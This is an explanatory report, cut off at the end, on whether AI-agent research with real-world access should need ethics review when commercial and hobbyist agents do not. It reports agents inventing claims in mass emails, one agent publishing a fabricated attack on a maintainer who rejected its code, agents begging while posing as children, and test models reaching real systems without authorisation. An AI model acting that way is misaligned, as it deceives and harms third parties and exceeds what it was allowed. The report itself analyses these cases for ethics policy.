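# Should AI agent research be reviewed when commercial agents with the same access are not?

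## What counts as research on AI agents, and who has to review it now?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment card. A plain chatbot only answers questions. An agent asked to find a hotel in Lyon for under €120 may open a dozen pages, compare prices, fill in a booking form and write to the hotel about parking, and each step depends on the result of the last. Researchers study agents by giving them tasks and recording what they do, sometimes in a sealed copy of a website and sometimes on the live internet.

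Some people propose requiring researchers to get an ethics committee's approval before they let an agent act on the live internet. Critics object that companies and hobbyists give agents the same powers without such approval, and that singling out research is therefore inconsistent and may do harm. Judging this dispute requires knowing what current rules count as research and who must follow them. Both depend far more on funding and on whether a study has human subjects than on what an agent can do.

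### Agents and their access

A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. The model writes a command, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the task is done or someone stops it. A model that is harmless in one scaffold can therefore be able to spend money in another. OpenClaw is a scaffold that Clark (2026), in the AI newsletter *Import AI 443*, describes as software that gives an agent access to everything on a user's computer.

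Real-world access is an agent's ability to affect people or systems outside the test by paying, browsing, posting or sending messages. An agent that orders printer paper with a card number, for example, takes money from an account and causes a shop to ship a box. Browsing counts too, because every page an agent opens sends a request to someone else's server. *ScrapeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents stay within the law when they collect data from websites, involved real requests to 1,895 sites.

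The messaging example is AI Village, in which the nonprofit Sage gives several agents computers, a group chat and a goal. On Christmas Day the goal was to do random acts of kindness, and the programmer Rob Pike received an unsolicited thank-you email that the software developer Simon Willison traced to the project. Pike and the owners of the 1,895 websites were third parties, meaning people or organisations affected by an agent they neither run nor signed up to use.

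### What an ethics committee does

An ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, approves, changes or refuses a study before it starts. *Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025) describes the committee's central task as weighing the risks to participants against the benefits to society and future generations.

The main American rules on such boards are in the Common Rule, the federal regulation that requires committee review of human-subjects research conducted or supported by the agencies that adopted it. Its text, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), requires a board of at least five people. They must include one member with mainly scientific concerns, one with mainly nonscientific concerns, and one with no other tie to the institution. For a full review, a majority of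 the members must meet, and a majority of those present must vote in favour. The board can require changes before it approves a study. If it refuses approval, it must give its reasons in writing and let the investigator respond.

Once the study is running, researchers must get approval before making any change, unless the change removes an immediate hazard to a subject. Studies that needed a full review normally come back to the board at least once a year. The institution must also have procedures for promptly reporting unanticipated problems that involve risks "to subjects or others". "Others" could include a third party whom an agent has harmed, but only in a study that the rule already covers.

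The committee does much less after the study, and its yearly review normally ends once only data analysis remains. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022), a report on how these committees handle AI, criticizes this timing because many harms of AI research become visible only later. It recommends a further evaluation at publication for high-risk work.

Peer reviewers sometimes provide a useful check, but only after the agents have acted. In *Agent Meltdowns* (2026), researchers injected errors into agents' tools and recorded the misbehaviour that followed. One incident involved a real website, which the team took off its list of targets. Peer reviewers then prompted an audit of all outbound connections in the relevant records, and the audit found no unauthorised contact with third parties.

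### Whom the Common Rule binds

The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation, including testing and evaluation, "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Running an agent on twenty shopping sites is therefore research if the aim is to learn how such agents behave, but not if the aim is to find a cheap kettle. The Belmont Report of 1979, the ethical statement behind the rule, separates research from practice along similar lines. The rule also excludes certain activities from its definition of research, including journalism and authorised national security operations.

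A human subject is a living individual about whom an investigator conducting research either obtains identifiable private information, or obtains information through intervention or interaction with the person and then uses or analyses it. Intervention includes manipulating a person's environment for research purposes, and interaction includes communication between investigator and subject.

Whether a person contacted by an agent fits this definition is still open to dispute. An email from the agent looks like communication, but the researcher may record only what the agent did. ACM Queue describes the same ambiguity for crowdworkers in machine learning, whose status depends on whether the data are about them or merely from them.

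Even a study that plainly has human subjects falls under the rule only if it is conducted, supported or otherwise regulated by a federal department or agency that has adopted the rule. According to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), 14 other departments and agencies joined it in adopting the uniform text in 1991. The eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, the government's continually updated online edition, still listed the same sections in June 2026. For studies that need board approval, the institution must give a written assurance that it will comply and certify that a board has approved the study. The funded work may not start until the agency has that certification.

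The rule therefore covers a university laboratory with a federal grant for human-subjects research. It generally does not cover a company that tests its own product with its own money, a nonprofit funded by private donations, or a hobbyist. However, an agency head can extend the requirements to other research that the agency supports or regulates, and state law may add protections. *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology* (Mollen, 2024) describes the same broad pattern across several technologies, with ethical duties tending to follow institutional borders and funding obligations.

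*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (August 2026) reports a small study that went ahead without formal ethics review or a ruling that it was exempt. The study was independently funded, and the researchers had no access to an ethics board. It compared three ways for users to control what an agent may do. The final sample was 113 people, who gave informed consent and each received $10.

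Published AI research in general also often doesn't report whether a study was reviewed. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, used a language model to annotate papers from two large AI conferences. Among papers that collected original data from people, 53.6% at NeurIPS and 9.9% at AAAI reported independent ethical review. Some studies may have been reviewed without the paper mentioning it, so these figures give only a rough idea of how often review takes place.

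Other countries draw the line differently but leave a similar gap. At the University of Oxford, a central committee governs research ethics and delegates the review of applications to subcommittees. Low-risk applications go to a small group, and those that raise concerns such as deception or vulnerable participants go to a full committee. Oxford's system applies to research by members of the university, whereas the American rule usually applies because of a federal grant. Companies still fall outside Oxford's system. European law does not close the gap either. As Kerasidou and colleagues point out, the EU's AI Act does not directly cover scientific research, and the United Kingdom has so far preferred voluntary guidelines to an AI statute.

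### Review triggered by access

The proposal would require an ethics committee to review any study that gives an agent real-world access, whether or not the study has human subjects. This is not a general legal duty, and the Common Rule does not require it. An Oxford workshop reported by Kerasidou and colleagues took a fairly similar approach. It recommended criteria for telling high-risk from low-risk AI research, and some participants warned that the presence of AI alone should not decide how much scrutiny a protocol gets. A review requirement based on access is at least partly consistent with that warning because it depends on what the system can do outside the laboratory.

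*Fetch, Read, Reuse* (November 2026) observed how AI search agents retrieve pages from websites the researchers had built, then checked the findings on live sites belonging to other people. The researchers asked their institution's board about the study, and the board confirmed that it involved no human data and needed no review.

*ScrapeBench* reports approval from the Hebrew University's board for the part with human participants, who used a web page to record their decisions about scraping and never scraped anything. The agents did send live requests to outside websites, and for them the ethics statement lists precautions that the researchers set themselves, such as a two-second gap between requests. A rule that based review on an agent's access would bring the agents' traffic before a committee as well. It would not cover the August study of permissions, in which real people took part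 but the agent worked in a scripted simulation with no real accounts.

When a board says "no review required," it is ruling only on its own jurisdiction, and researchers remain free to consider third parties themselves, as the two teams plainly did. But Pater, Fiesler and Zimmer observe in *No Humans Here* that many research communities rely on boards' determinations to set the scope of their ethical decisions, even for work outside human-subjects research. Where they do, researchers can easily mistake a ruling that no human data are involved for a finding that nobody will be affected. This risk is probably the best reason to want some kind of trigger for review, though it does not settle whether reading a public page should count for as much as spending money.

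### Reviewed research, unreviewed research and ordinary use

This report uses three terms for the ways people run agents. Reviewed research needs approval from an ethics committee outside the research team before it starts. Unreviewed research is testing or experimenting that doesn't need an outside committee's approval, such as most company product tests and hobby experiments. Ordinary use is running an agent to get something done, without trying to learn anything general.

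This report counts a company's tests as unreviewed research even if the company's own ethics committee checks them, because the committee is voluntary. Some companies have such committees, although the Ada Lovelace Institute found that many of them keep their processes and decisions private.

*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), a university study of the technical traces that web agents leave, is an example of reviewed research. The researchers obtained their host university's approval, then sent agents to websites they had built. In extremely rare cases, an agent left for a third party's site. The researchers were monitoring the agents by hand, checked that no harm was occurring and were ready to stop the run.

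An AI company's pre-release tests are research that normally goes unreviewed, even when a test goes wrong and affects outsiders. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that some of the company's models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a human. Such a control limits what a model can do during a test, but it is not a prior review of whether the test should take place.

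According to Mollen, research ethics rules mostly do not cover privately funded A/B tests, in which a company gives different users different versions of a product and compares the results. This is so even though such a test can look much like research. For example, if a shop gives half of its customers an agent that asks before it pays and the other half one that does not, the comparison is systematic, and the company may well learn something general about trust in agents.

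A customer's use of their own shopping agent is ordinary use, not research. Noema's *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World* gives the example of a person who photographs a dented package and whose agent then files a complaint, requests a replacement and schedules the return pickup. The customer wants an undamaged package and is not trying to learn how agents behave in general. The agent still affects a third party, the seller, who has to deal with the complaint.

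## Why does reviewing only research look inconsistent?

Two incidents less than two months apart show why critics call research-only review inconsistent. In each, an agent with its own computer and accounts did something unwelcome to a software developer who had no part in the project. A research-only review rule based on access would probably have covered the first project, which a nonprofit ran to learn about agents, but not the second, which an anonymous hobbyist ran and which did more harm.

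### The thank-you emails and the attack post

AI Village, the project behind the Christmas email to Rob Pike, has run since April 2025. Its agents have full internet access and their own Google accounts, and Sage sets them a new goal every few weeks. Standard benchmarks test narrow skills in controlled settings. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* instead presents the project as a way to see what agents do with an open-ended goal.

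The trouble with email had begun that autumn, when Sage told the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could and, in another round, to create a popular daily puzzle game. Within two weeks, the agents running on Anthropic's Claude models had tried to send charities and games journalists about 300 emails promoting their work. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had made up most of the addresses, according to AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* Most of the emails contained errors or made-up claims. For example, the agents told other charities that Heifer International had validated or even adopted their tool for checking eligibility for benefits, when Heifer had turned it down.

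Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, used the project's public logs to reconstruct what happened on Christmas Day. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's address in the public record of a code change, then needed several sessions to type and send the email. It had already thanked two other well-known programmers that morning. The email disclosed that its sender was an AI system, but this did not lessen Pike's anger. Willison objected that Sage let agents email strangers without a human checking the messages first.

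Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, replied that the project tests how well agents perform real-world tasks, such as running a merchandise store or organising an event, and that the agents need a way to interact with the world to do this. By then, Sage had told the agents to stop sending unsolicited emails. Binksmith conceded that it probably should have done so when they first began emailing charities. Sage now requires agents to request approval before contacting anyone who hasn't written to them first. AI Village staff approve a message only if it would provide substantial value to the recipient. They introduced this check after seeing agents overestimate that value or ignore it.

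The hobbyist's agent, called MJ Rathbun, ran on the OpenClaw scaffold. In February 2026 it proposed a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because matplotlib requires a human who understands the code to be involved in each contribution. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. According to Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), the agent's post presented invented details as fact.

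The operator came forward anonymously some days later and called the project a kind of social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. In a statement that The Shamblog reproduced, the operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted, and described supervising the agent with replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on one of its code changes, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. After the attack drew complaints, the operator told the agent to act more professionally, then left it running for six days.

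Nobody has verified this account. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. If the operator did direct the attack, the case would be weaker evidence about unsupervised agents, but it would still show that someone could give an agent this access and use it against a stranger without anyone's prior approval.

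### How alike the two cases are

The two agents had much the same access. Each could browse the web, publish text and contact strangers from its own accounts. MJ Rathbun's operator took one precaution, running the agent on a separate virtual machine. This kept the operator's personal data from leaking but did not protect Shambaugh.

Oversight differed more, though less than the labels "nonprofit project" and "hobby" might suggest. Sage put its name on AI Village and published the logs, so Willison could find out who was responsible within a day. Shambaugh had nobody to complain to. The operator had also switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. But Sage rarely steps in while its agents are working, because it wants to observe them acting on their own. It described the false emails publicly on 21 November but told the agents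 to stop only about five weeks later, after Pike complained. Neither Tekofsky's review of the year nor the operator's statement mentions a review by an outside ethics committee.

Both operators were also curious about what an agent could do if they mostly left it alone. Sage did more to make its observations useful to others, publishing its findings and later offering transcripts to researchers. Even so, Tekofsky calls the results existence proofs rather than controlled measurements, since each model had only one running copy with its own accumulated memory. The operator of MJ Rathbun had a question but apparently no plan for answering it systematically.

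The harms differed in size. Pike lost a little time and got very angry, and some charities and journalists received false claims. Shambaugh was publicly attacked by name over his character and spent hours that day writing a reply. He also worried that a future employer's chatbot might find the post and repeat it. Roughly a quarter of the people who commented on the dispute sided with the agent, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

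These two cases show that a rule aimed at research can miss the worse of two similar incidents, though they can't show which kind of operator does more harm on average. They also show how hard it is to say what counts as research. If calling the project an experiment had meant seeking approval, the operator of MJ Rathbun could have called it a coding assistant instead.

### The objection, step by step

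The critics' argument, known here as the consistency objection, has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Activities that expose third parties to similar risks should face similar scrutiny, unless there is some other relevant difference between them.
2. Companies and hobbyists give agents the same real-world access as researchers do, and expose third parties to similar risks.
3. Companies and hobbyists don't need an ethics committee's approval before they do so.
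4. There is no other relevant difference between research and these activities.
5. Therefore, requiring a committee's approval for research alone is inconsistent.

Premise 1 is hard to reject, because it only requires a reason when a rule treats similar risks differently. Premises 2 and 3 are factual claims. Having the same tools is not enough to establish Premise 2, since two agents with email accounts can pose very different risks if one is allowed to email only its owner's colleagues. Premise 3 is true of committee review, but a company's agent may face other checks, such as consumer law or a payment provider's terms. If those checks serve the same purpose as committee review, the inconsistency is smaller than it looks.

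Most of the moral disagreement is about premise 4. A defender of research-only review can accept the other premises and still reject the conclusion by naming one morally relevant difference between research and commercial agents. That difference must also be large enough to justify the current gap, in which research needs a committee's prior approval and commercial agents need none.

### Unfairness, futility and counterproductiveness

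Critics who call it inconsistent to review only research may mean that the rule is unfair, that it is pointless, or that it makes matters worse. Each claim needs different evidence, and any one of them could be right while the others are wrong.

The unfairness version follows the numbered argument most closely. The complaint is that researchers must fill in forms, wait for a decision and perhaps change their plans, while others may do the same thing without review. This holds only if the risks are similar and premise 4 is true. It doesn't depend on how burdensome review is or how many agents are already online.

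Third parties can make a fairness complaint too. Mollen describes the present system as giving participants and bystanders unequal access to protection. Suppose a university's agent and a hobbyist's agent each email the same person. A committee may have considered how the university's email would affect her, but nobody had to consider the effect of the hobbyist's. She can complain about that gap, but it gives her no reason to want less protection from the university.

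The futility version is that people will meet these agents whatever researchers do, so reviewing research protects hardly anyone. By autumn 2026, there were plenty of examples of such encounters. Schneier (2026), in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, reproduced an email whose sender described itself as an agent with a server, a digital wallet holding $4.75 and 24 hours to turn that into $10. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, reported that agents were begging for $20 and saying they would otherwise be shut down, and that some were pretending to be children. Kgomo, in *When the Senders Are Machines*, found that iLands, a platform for running agents, lets them have their own email addresses and contact people if their permissions allow it, after one of them offered a memo on how to position a product.

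In October 2026, an agent called Velvet Vale introduced itself on the mailing list of the Association of Internet Researchers, which has about 7,500 subscribers. The association had told the agent in September that it wasn't welcome, but the agent signed up through the automated form anyway and read along for weeks. Kettemann reports in *Klopft ein KI-Agent an die Tür* that a private individual provided the technical set-up.

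These cases support the claim that exposure to agents is already common. The argument that reviewing research is futile also assumes that research adds very little to that exposure and that small reductions in it aren't worth having. The second assumption is doubtful. Suppose that agents send a million unwanted emails a year, that research accounts for 1% of them, and that review would prevent half of those. The total would fall by only 0.5%, but people would receive 5,000 fewer unwanted emails. Whether that justifies review depends on how bad the emails are and how burdensome review is, and the other 990,000 emails don't determine either.

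The inconsistency also depends on research exposing people to the same kinds of risk as ordinary use, and sometimes it doesn't. A team that breaks an agent's tools on purpose to see how the agent misbehaves may cause failures that customers would rarely encounter. Reviewing that study could prevent harm that ordinary use wouldn't have caused.

The counterproductiveness version makes the strongest claim, that review would leave people worse off than no review. For this to be true, review would have to stop, delay or move a meaningful amount of research. That research would have to be useful for making agents safer, or it would have to move to a setting where people take less care. The resulting harm would also have to exceed the harm that committees prevent.

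The second condition is at least plausible. *Agents of Chaos* notes that such agents are already widely deployed, but that there is limited evidence about which failures occur when they run continuously among real people and other agents. Moltbook, a social network for agents, registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks. When so many agents are running and so little is known about how they fail, delaying a study can do harm. But this doesn't show that review would cause long delays, or that the delayed studies would be the useful ones.

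A critic can consistently argue that review is both futile and counterproductive, even though the first objection implies that review changes little and the second that it changes a lot. Review might barely reduce the number of unwanted emails people receive and still slow down research on the agents that send them.

The three versions also call for different remedies. Reviewing everybody would remove the unfairness and answer the futility complaint, at least in theory. It wouldn't shorten delays to useful research, and might lengthen them if committees had to handle far more applications. Someone who mainly worries that review is counterproductive should therefore want faster or lighter review of research, whether or not companies and hobbyists are reviewed too.

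### Smithells's patients and Hansson's boundary problem

The complaint is much older than AI agents. In the 1970s the British paediatrician Richard Smithells remarked that he needed permission to give a drug to half of his patients, but not to give it to all of them. Comparing treated patients with untreated ones makes it a trial, which a committee has to approve. A doctor who believes in the drug can prescribe it to everyone without that approval, even though this exposes twice as many people and the doctor learns less without an untreated group for comparison.

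Under the proposed rule, a university team that gives an agent an email account for a week may need approval, while a company can give the same agent to every customer. The parallel with medicine is imperfect, because Smithells's patients came to him for treatment, and a doctor who prescribes a drug is at least trying to help the person who takes it. An agent's operator, whether a researcher or a hobbyist, usually isn't trying to help the strangers it contacts. A defender of the medical rule can say that ordinary treatment serves the patient and research may not. That reply is much weaker when the people at risk are third parties, because both research and ordinary use expose them to risk for somebody else's purposes.

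In 2011, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson asked what, if anything, justifies stricter demands on research than on the same activity done for other purposes. He called this the boundary problem. It arises in many activities, including fishing, traffic planning, sport and business. A scientist who wants to interview people must often get a committee's approval, while a journalist who asks the same questions need not. Wilson and Hunter had addressed the problem a year earlier and defended treating research as a special case.

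The boundary problem is the question of what justifies reviewing only research, and it leaves open whether a justification exists. It is also very broad, because answering it for agents would require comparing a study with every other use of an agent, from a company's product test to a customer's complaint about a dented package.

### Four differences that Mollen rejects

Mollen (2024) makes a narrower argument, pointing out that the divide between strict and loose ethical demands falls within research, rather than between research and other activities. Reviewed research faces strict demands, while unreviewed research, such as a police force's trial of crime-prediction software, faces loose ones. Mollen examines four differences between the two kinds of research that might justify treating them differently.

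Mollen argues that differences in risk can't justify regulating some research and not the rest. Unregulated research wouldn't need regulation if it were harmless, but Mollen gives examples of harm, including an experimental Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian. Both kinds of research include risky and harmless work.

This answer doesn't rule out that one category is much more dangerous on average, even if both contain dangerous cases. Regulators often rely on averages when they can't inspect every case. But defending research-only review this way would require evidence that research agents are the riskier group, and the AI Village and MJ Rathbun incidents provide none. Mollen also does not claim that regulation would have prevented the harms, and notes that there is little evidence on whether research ethics rules make people safer.

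The second difference is the setting. Some ethicists argue that researchers may study behaviour in public without asking for consent. Mollen replies that the setting may change what a researcher owes people there, but that regulated and unregulated researchers often work in the same setting. The same is true of agents, since a university's agent and a company's agent can email the same inbox.

A third possible difference is the goal. University researchers may want knowledge and companies may want profit, but Mollen observes that either kind of research can serve commerce, address social problems or satisfy curiosity. A goal may sometimes be important enough to override a particular protection, but that is a reason to examine each study's goal rather than exempt a whole category in advance.

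The fourth is the researcher's professional role. Doctors and lawyers have special duties because of their jobs, so perhaps scientists do too. Mollen considers two grounds for this. One is that science depends on public trust, but it isn't clear that the stricter rules produce this trust, and companies also need the public to trust their research. The other is that public money brings public duties. But public bodies such as the police also run experiments with public money, often without research ethics rules, and companies test their products on publicly funded roads and networks.

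Mollen adds that tying rules to roles would place the heaviest demands on whichever profession was most willing to accept them. A company could then reject outside rules by saying that following them is not part of its researchers' job. But Mollen calls the discussion of roles somewhat inconclusive and leaves open whether different professional settings could justify different duties. This rejection is the weakest of the four. Mollen then turns to another argument, that unequal rules invite researchers to avoid review.

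Even if all four rejections succeed, they don't establish enough to support the consistency objection. Mollen's 2024 argument compares reviewed research with unreviewed research, while Hansson compares research with everything else. Mollen's argument therefore challenges the practice of reviewing a university's study of an agent when a company's test of the same agent goes unreviewed. It doesn't show that a study should be treated like a customer who wants a refund, because the customer isn't doing research.

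The MJ Rathbun case could count as either research or ordinary use. If the agent's operator was running a social experiment, it was unreviewed research, and Mollen's argument applies directly. If the operator mainly wanted bugs fixed, it was ordinary use, and whether it should be treated like a study depends on the answer to Hansson's wider question. The objection is therefore stronger when it cites company tests than when it cites the millions of people who use agents for errands.

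### Review less, or review more?

Even if nothing justifies reviewing research agents but not commercial ones, it doesn't follow that researchers should be free of review. The objection rests on the principle that similar activities should face similar scrutiny, which doesn't determine how much. A government could satisfy that principle by reviewing nobody, reviewing everybody, or replacing committees with some other check that applies to all.

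Mollen accepts this, writing that both of the paper's main arguments "can swing in two ways". The legal scholar James Grimmelmann, whom Mollen quotes, made the same point about experiments on social media users. Mollen thinks there is a stronger case for bringing unregulated research closer to the regulated kind, but refers readers to Hansson for that argument instead of making it in the paper.

The inconsistency alone doesn't settle whether to extend review to hobbyists or drop it for researchers. That depends on whether the scrutiny researchers face is worthwhile in itself. Someone who thinks a committee would usefully have asked Sage about strangers' inboxes has a reason to want hobbyists asked the same question, while someone who thinks it would have taken three months to approve a harmless email has a reason to spare both groups the review.

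This is also why "others do it too" isn't a defence by itself. A restaurant that fails a hygiene inspection may have a fair complaint that the inspector never visits the food trucks outside, but its kitchen is still dirty. Similarly, a researcher can show that a rule singles out research without showing that it was acceptable to email a stranger. What the agent did to Pike is no better or worse because another agent did something nastier to Shambaugh seven weeks later. Sage didn't rely on this defence. Binksmith could have pointed to all the other automated email that people receive, but admitted that the change should have come sooner.

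Common practice does matter in that it can change what people expect and accept. Most website owners know that automated programs visit their pages, so one more visit may wrong nobody. But this depends on people accepting the practice, not just on its being widespread. People don't seem to have accepted unsolicited contact from agents. When Velvet Vale introduced itself to the internet researchers, the association removed it within hours, and most of the more than 100 replies over the next two days expressed rejection or ethical concern.

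## Do commercial and hobbyist agents have the same access, and does nobody check them?

The consistency objection rests partly on two factual claims. One is that companies and hobbyists give agents the same access as researchers do, with similar risks, and the other is that they don't need an ethics committee's approval. They don't need that approval, but companies do test their agents, a few laws apply to the makers, and people who are harmed can sometimes sue. The claim of equal access is well supported for the tools themselves. It is much less clear that the risks are similar, because several serious incidents in 2026 happened in tests that ran without the safeguards customers get.

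### What products let agents do

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues) is the fullest survey of commercial agents. It documents 30 products as they stood on 31 December 2025. Each had to be able to change things on a computer, choose its own tools and make at least three tool calls without help. Twelve are chat applications (such as ChatGPT Agent and Manus), five work mainly through a browser or a device (including Perplexity Comet and ChatGPT Atlas), and 13 automate office work.

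The browser agents come closest to what the AI Village agents could do. Staufer and colleagues consider them riskier than chatbots that only search the web, because they can run in the background, start work when an event triggers them and make transactions directly. In the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, a summary of the survey, the same team puts browser agents at level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale of autonomy. At level 4 the user mainly approves the agent's actions, and at level 5 the user only watches.

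Companies also offer agents that can make purchases and phone calls. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, it said the product could browse, fill in forms and buy things for a user. In November 2025, Google began offering American shoppers an AI system that phones local shops to ask about stock and prices, and another that buys a product once its price falls to a level the shopper has chosen. Agents on the iLands platform already write to strangers from their own email addresses.

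A researcher who gives an agent a browser, an inbox and a payment card is giving it access that a customer can also get. The agents differ in how much they may do without asking. OpenAI said ChatGPT Agent would request permission before consequential steps such as a purchase, and Google's shopping system asks the buyer to confirm. Sage, by contrast, originally let its agents send email without anyone looking at it first.

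These confirmations mainly protect the customer. Someone approving an email to a hotel checks that it asks for the right dates, and has little reason to ask whether the hotel wants to hear from an agent at all. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* describes a similar safeguard. An attacker might trick an agent into requesting a web address that contains part of the user's email, which the attacker's website would then log. OpenAI's defence against this keeps the user's data private, but does nothing for the owner of an honest website who would prefer fewer visits from agents.

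Third parties often can't tell that they are dealing with a commercial agent. In the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues found that most of the 30 products don't disclose by default that they are AI systems. The AI Village agent that wrote to Rob Pike did disclose this. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests cryptographically, which lets a site verify where a request came from. Staufer and colleagues also found that browser agents often ignore robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner lists the pages that automated programs should leave alone. The companies justify this by saying that the agent is acting for a human user.

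### What hobbyists can do with an open scaffold

The claim of equal access is almost literally true for hobbyists. OpenClaw is free, and a university team and a teenager can download the same software. It runs on the user's own machine, takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, controls a browser, runs commands and can start tasks on a schedule. The user decides which accounts to connect and whether the agent must ask before using them. MJ Rathbun's operator mostly let the agent act without asking.

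Hobbyists face some limits from the companies whose models they use. A person who connects OpenClaw to a commercial model has to accept the provider's terms and is subject to the safeguards it applies to all users. Those limits don't apply if the person runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own computer. Researchers can do the same, so these limits don't separate research from hobby use either.

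The Index contains little information about any of this. It covers only products that work without software engineering and excludes development frameworks. Its cut-off came just before OpenClaw became popular in early 2026. Its figures therefore describe the most established part of the market, where one would expect the most testing and paperwork.

### What companies disclose about safety

The Index team started with 95 candidate agents, found with the help of language models, and cut these to 30. Each agent had to meet the requirements on autonomy and be an important, public, general-purpose product. To count as important, it needed at least 10,000 searches, at least 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, or a developer that was worth at least $1 billion, belonged to one of several industry groups, or had signed certain safety commitments. Seven experts then used public material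 to fill in 45 fields of information for each agent. The companies had four weeks to correct mistakes, but only 23% had replied by publication.

For 25 of the 30 agents, the team found no published results from the company's own safety tests, and for 23 it found no information about third-party testing. Of the 13 agents it rated as having the highest levels of autonomy, only four had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Across all 30 agents, 135 of the 240 safety fields were empty.

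An empty field doesn't prove that nobody tested the product. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" where they found no public information, and "None" only where they had confirmed that something was absent. A company may test an agent thoroughly and keep the results private, perhaps because they would help competitors or attackers. The team also recorded information only about the agent, not the model inside it. Nearly all 30 agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so an agent with an empty safety record may still contain a model that its developer tested at length.

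That is only partly reassuring, because testing the model doesn't show what the agent will do with a customer's inbox. The Index adds that one company often supplies the model, another builds the agent and a third deploys it, so nobody is clearly responsible for the result.

The disclosure figures matter less for the consistency objection than they seem to. They show that an outsider usually can't find out whether anyone considered third parties before a commercial agent went on sale, but they can't show that commercial agents go untested. A university committee's deliberations are usually private too, but the researcher can at least say that an independent body approved the study.

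### Checks before release and remedies after harm

For most commercial agents, the closest thing to an ethics committee is the company's own review before release. This review can protect third parties if the company tests for harm to outsiders. Anthropic, for example, publishes a system card with each new model that describes how the model behaved in tests. It also publishes a broader risk report every three to six months. It has extended its monitoring to most of the agents its staff use internally, and OpenAI has since tightened its internal review.

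But these reviews depend on the company's judgement, and they miss problems. After several of its models broke into real systems during tests, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed any sign of misbehaviour this severe. The tests can also cause the harm they are meant to prevent, as those break-ins show.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, adds some legal force. It applies to developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The largest of them must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, along with certain information about each new model when they release it. These duties apply before any harm occurs, and they mostly protect third parties. But a risk counts as catastrophic only if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than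 $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Harms such as an unwanted email or a false accusation against a programmer fall far below that threshold.

The Act also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but again it defines these narrowly. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't have covered the 2026 incidents at OpenAI (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

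The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply, and asks signatories to assess dangers such as large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control before a model reaches the market. Developers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, or within two days in the worst cases, according to Nolan. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported the wiki incident, but not when it did so. As in California, the duties fall on the developers of powerful models. Nobody has to submit a particular use of an agent for approval, and a hobbyist who runs one has no comparable duty.

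Consumer law protects an agent's customers more than the other people it deals with. A regulator may take action against a company that misleads people about what its shopping agent will buy, but a seller who deals with the agent usually can't rely on that. Anti-spam laws give recipients some protection against commercial email, and California bars people from using an undisclosed bot to deceive someone into a purchase or a vote.

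Liability law lets third parties seek compensation, but only after they have been harmed. Someone defamed by an agent can sue its operator if they can find out who that is. From 9 December 2026, a revised EU directive also makes it easier to claim against the makers of defective software, including AI systems, even for people who didn't buy the product. The directive covers injury, damaged property and destroyed personal data, so it wouldn't have helped Pike or Shambaugh. It also exempts free software developed outside a business.

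The threat of a lawsuit can also prevent harm, since a company with a lot of money has reason to be careful. It deters anonymous hobbyists much less, because they may be impossible to identify and unable to pay damages.

Platforms sometimes sue as well. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, alleging that the agent entered customers' Amazon accounts without Amazon's permission and disguised itself as an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that the agent acts for the customer and should have the customer's rights. Amazon was a third party, so in a sense the law was protecting third parties. But Amazon sued only after the agent had started shopping on its site, and few owners of small websites could afford to do the same.

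These checks leave a gap roughly where an ethics committee would work. Those that apply in advance deal with catastrophes or depend on the company's goodwill, and those that would cover a single stranger mostly come too late to prevent harm. The objection's third premise therefore holds, and research and commercial agents are treated inconsistently when it comes to small harms to third parties. The inconsistency is smaller for very large harms, where a company releasing a powerful model may face more scrutiny than a university team that sends a few agents to a website.

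### The incidents of 2026

A defender of research-only review could argue that research agents are more dangerous than products with the same tools, citing a series of incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

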